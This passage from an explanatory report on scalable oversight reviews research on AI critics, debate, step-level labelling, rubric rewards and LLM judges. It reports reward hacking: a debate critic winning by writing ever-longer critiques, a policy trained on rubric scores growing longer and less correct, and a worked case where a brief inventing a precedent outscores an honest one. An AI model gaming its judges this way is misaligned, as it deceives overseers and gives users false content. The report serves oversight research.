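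The simplest of these methods is to have a model list an output's faults for the labeller. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). To test it, they had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Other labellers then looked for flaws, with no time limit, and some of them saw eight AI critiques of each summary.

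| | Without AI critiques | With AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that labellers found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of labellers' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

If labellers guess whenever they miss the flaw, this rise in d would take label accuracy from about 64% to 73%. The critiques helped labellers find more flaws without making their objections noticeably less valid, but the assisted group still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was to find flaws rather than to choose between two outputs, which Saunders and colleagues had tried first and found harder to work with.

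*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, recorded their changes, and ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT on these rankings.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. They made fewer comments than the critic and sometimes didn't know the software library involved, so both attention and knowledge limited them.

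The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second labellers working without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. About three in four of the critic's warnings did not substantially change the rating.

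AI critics report false problems as well as real ones. In the OpenAI experiments, longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The code samples were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines, which are the closest match to a term changing meaning between page 3 and page 31 of a proof. They also did not train a model on the assisted labels, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases.

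False alarms can cancel out a gain in detection. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports how AI overseers judged work with and without a detailed trace, which is a record of how the work was done. The figures below are for 1,000 items, half of them flawed.

| | Flawed items approved | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 7 | 195 |
| Detailed trace | 0 | 300 |

The detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. It would make preference labels worse, because the extra false alarms cut their accuracy from 80% to 70% even though overseers catch every error with the trace. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 points.

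### Debate

A critic's false alarms might do less harm if another model could answer them. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong.

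Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but did not consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A labeller reading a long proof is in the second situation, because the whole argument is on the page.

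In their own experiments, people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is still not far above guessing, but when judges are right more than half the time, pooling their labels tends to make the majority more accurate than a single judge. If all judges were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a majority of 101 would be right about 4% of the time before the debate and 94% afterwards.

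AI judges benefited less. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They paired strong debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One debater proposed a solution, and the other, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy in three of the five pairings and had no effect in the other two.

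Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the three of five pairings where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before, so they had become better at detecting errors. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit at lower cost. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

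Debate can also slow reward hacking during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
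|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Program that checked the final answer | 77.3% |

Accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell with the judge alone. This was the more useful result, because developers who can't measure accuracy would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every time. The researchers solved this with limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that such limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. Explaining a gap in a 40-page proof may well take more than 150 words.

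Harder questions may weaken debate in other ways. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may reach a good answer by recognising patterns it can't put into words. Debate would then reward the model for choosing an answer that is easier to defend. A long argument may also contain a flaw that the opposing debater can't find.

### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

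Researchers need to know the right answers to test whether any of these methods improves error detection. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes using tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. Non-specialists attempt the tasks with an AI system's help, and researchers compare their answers with the specialists'.

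In the first trial, people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and questions about long texts that they had limited time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done unaided. This is encouraging, but multiple-choice questions are easier to set up and score than a search for flaws in a legal brief.

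Later experiments show that the benefit of AI help depends heavily on whether the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the AI's judgement with its evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on the cases the AI had got wrong. Showing them two contrasting judgements seemed to reduce the problem.

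Labellers most need help when the model that wrote the output was wrong. If the AI helping them is the same model or a similar one, it may make the same mistake and give them a reason to stop looking for errors.

Experiments on long answers also need reliable records of where the flaws are. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets for this purpose.

| Dataset | Contents | How the researchers established the flaws |
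|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 problems, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 altered an expert's solution, and the researchers checked the change |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions, most of which GPT-4 got wrong | Two clinicians assessed GPT-4's reasoning |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language | Two or three specialists reviewed every sentence |
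| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | Experts reviewed deceptive solutions, often rewriting them to make the errors subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | Tests confirmed the planted bugs, and two programmers reviewed each solution |

Building them showed how uncertain expert labels can be. The clinicians could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, yet on 97 of the 319 questions neither clinician chose the official answer. Some of those official answers may have been wrong, so the researchers excluded the 97 questions from their tests. In the surgical arguments, at least one of the two reviewers objected to 1,077 sentences, but both objected to only 598.

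The programming data shows why it matters which flaw a judge names. Each solution had an argument from GPT-4 that reached the correct verdict, but the programmers found something wrong with that argument in 323 of the 648 cases. A critic can therefore give the wrong reason for correctly rejecting a solution, and a test that records only the verdict would count this as a success.

### Labelling single steps

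Instead of choosing between two complete outputs, labellers can mark each step as right or wrong. Someone must then examine every step, so an error can't be missed because a reader skipped a page. The developer also learns where the output failed. Recchia and colleagues describe PRM800K, a public collection of 800,000 such labels on mathematical solutions. Its creators found that training on step labels worked significantly better than training on final answers alone, and their step-trained model solved 78% of problems in a competition-level test.

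Labelling steps carefully takes a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematically trained annotators mark 1,860 steps in 200 AI solutions to recent competition problems. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step.

The results also show that counting correct steps is a poor way to score a proof. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only four completely correct solutions out of 72. A reward based on the share of correct steps would give many of the failed proofs a respectable score. Basing the reward on the worst step would better match the standard for a valid proof.

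AI checkers can do some of this labelling, but the weaker ones in that study marked almost every step as correct. One model built to score steps got 78.3 on an older test of finding the first error, but only 37.3 on the study's test. GPT-5, the best checker tested in 2025, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect steps) of 87% on single steps. Its balanced accuracy was 71% for naming the first mistake or saying there wasn't one.

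False alarms accumulate over a long proof. If a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly faulting each correct step, independently of the others, a valid proof of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of passing. Checkers therefore need a way to withdraw mistaken objections.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a step-by-step check on 21 research-level proofs. An AI agent had to write out the reasoning behind every step in detail and justify every outside result it used. If it thought it had found a flaw, it had to recheck the objection before rejecting the proof. An ordinary check of the whole proof caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. The step-by-step method rejected all ten, but it also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones.

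One of those three relied on a convention that specialists take for granted. The model did not recognise the convention, so it did not accept it as an assumption. The two extra detections were both proofs that presented unfamiliar, incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. This is the kind of error that matters most, but with so few proofs, the two detections are weak evidence.

Even if every step is labelled correctly, the labels can miss a flaw in the overall design. Each step can be correct in a proof that leaves out a case, an accurate backtest that reports only the best of 1,000 strategies, or a brief that omits the court decision that defeats it. Someone also has to check the whole document against what it should contain.

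Pandit and colleagues note that many automatic step scorers estimate whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is true. If a proof is written in a formal language, Lean can check the steps instead.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A rubric can ask about the whole document. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a typical formula for the reward:

reward = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

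where w_k is the weight of item k, and s_k is 1 if the judge thinks the output meets it and 0 otherwise.

A rubric can help judges catch errors by directing them to a specific problem, such as a missing case. If the rubric's author did not foresee an error, the rubric may make judges more consistent without helping them find it. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' preferences distinguished better documents from worse ones far more clearly than their rubric scores did.

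*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model learns when rubric scores are its reward. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong LLM judge scoring its answers against a rubric. Three leading models then checked the results.

With the weak judge, the reward rose quickly, but much of the improvement was false. By the end of the medical run, the three stronger models all rejected 65% of the items the judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both often gave credit for an item that had two requirements when the answer met only one.

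The rubrics caused a separate problem. On the medical questions, the three leading models preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. They also scored particular qualities from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
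| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Less than 9% rewarded avoiding faults or getting claims right. A rubric can easily list what a good answer should mention, but it can't list every possible error. After training, the model's answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The model clearly learned to satisfy the rubrics better than it learned to answer well, though the evidence is correlational and language models made all of these judgements.

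The weights in a rubric can favour a flawed output even when the judge notices the flaw. Suppose a rubric for a legal brief has five content items worth 18 points each, one of which is citing a precedent for the main argument, and a sixth item worth 10 points for describing every authority accurately. An honest brief that admits there is no precedent scores 82. A brief that invents one scores 90 if the judge catches the invention and 100 if not, so training would reward the invention either way.

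Two recent proposals try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. It measures exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. Neither method can make up for a missing criterion unless whoever repairs the rubric thinks to add it.

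### LLM judges on long outputs

An LLM judge can read a whole document faster than a person can read the first few pages. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges agree with people. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, whereas most earlier tests of LLM judges used outputs of a few hundred.

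The researchers compared eight judges with and without a rubric, and with and without reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report. Across the 32 combinations, the judges matched the human verdicts 56% of the time on average, and 67% of the time in the best combination. Some of the disagreement reflects taste, particularly in creative writing, and a judge's failure to return a verdict counted as an error.

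Reference material helped most when judges had to decide whether a final answer was correct, raising average accuracy from 55% to 82%. Rubrics raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews. Giving judges both was slightly worse overall than giving them reference material alone.

Several mistakes resembled those of a hurried labeller. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general background and only a few sentences dealt with the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 points, and the human assessor gave it 5.87. Some judges' choices also depended heavily on which document came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the medical reviews in each pair, GPT-5.2 contradicted its earlier choice in 56% of pairs,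 and one version of Qwen3-32B did so in 21%.

Accuracy fell with length on three of the six datasets, but some judges did better on longer texts in creative writing, so length alone does not explain these results. The judges date from mid-2026 or earlier, and current models may do better.

LLM judges are most useful when they have something reliable to compare the output with. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave models Olympiad proofs and a correct solution to each problem. Two inexpensive models agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts about as often as leading models did, around 86 to 88% of the time in the first run. One of the two cost $0.0016 a proof, compared with $0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7.

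Even when three inexpensive judges all had to approve a proof, humans had failed about one in seven of the approved proofs. That share would rise on harder problems. About a third of the proofs in Grayzel's test were good enough to pass. If only 5% were, and the judges' error rates stayed the same, about 62% of the proofs they approved would be bad, so a developer who trained on their verdicts would mostly be rewarding bad proofs.

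The evidence supports using LLM judges instead of hurried people for tedious checking, such as reviewing every line of a program or comparing a proof with a known solution, but not treating them as independent experts. Like people, they favour answers that seem to cover more, and in the Allen Institute's study the LLM judge agreed less often with deep experts than with near-experts. No study has yet compared LLM judges directly with hurried labellers on proofs, trading strategies and legal briefs.

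### Safeguards for the labels themselves

Developers who still need people's judgements can at least measure how good those judgements are. They can plant errors in a small share of documents, as McAleese and colleagues did with code, and mix in documents they know to be sound. They can then measure how often labellers catch the planted errors and how often they raise false alarms on sound documents. Labellers should have to name the error, because otherwise rejecting a flawed document for the wrong reason would count as a detection.

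Suppose a labeller finds 15 errors in 50 altered documents. The estimated detection rate is 0.3, with a margin of about 0.13 either way. If labellers who miss the error choose the flawed document 80% of the time, they must detect more than 37.5% of errors to beat chance. The estimate is below that threshold, so this labeller's judgements may well do more harm than good.

Planted errors may not resemble the model's own. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were generally more severe and harder to spot than natural bugs that labellers had already caught, but that comparison leaves out the natural bugs nobody caught. The test should also include deletions.

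A second safeguard is to let labellers answer "cannot tell". Suppose a labeller with a detection rate of 0.3 and no false alarms reads 100 pairs. If the labeller must always choose, and guesses after missing the error, about 65 labels will be right and 35 wrong. Together they carry about as much information as nine error-free labels. If the labeller answers only after finding the error, the developer gets 30 correct labels and 70 blanks, which is more than three times as much information from the same reading. The blanks also show which documents need an expert.

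Labellers may not use the option to decline a task without encouragement. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI could decline tasks, but they declined only 4%, typically because the material was not in English or was broken. Payment can help. A labeller who guesses between two outputs is right half the time, so guessing loses money only if the penalty for a wrong label is larger than the payment for a right one. Developers can apply this rule to documents with planted errors, so they don't need to know the right label for every document.

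The remaining labels will still come mainly from pairs with visible errors. To learn about pairs without visible errors, developers can pay experts to examine a small random sample for as long as they need. Distinguishing labels that are 55% accurate from random ones takes about 400 audited pairs. At $10,000 for each pair of 40-page proofs, the audit would cost $4 million. Developers need to repeat it as training changes the policy's outputs.

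Experts should record their own verdict before they see the AI's critique or the original label, because seeing either first may sway them, as perhaps happened with the four conference reviewers. They can then read the critique and reconsider. Developers can also send experts the outputs that an AI critic rates as most suspicious, but should count those separately, because they are poor evidence of how accurate ordinary labels are.
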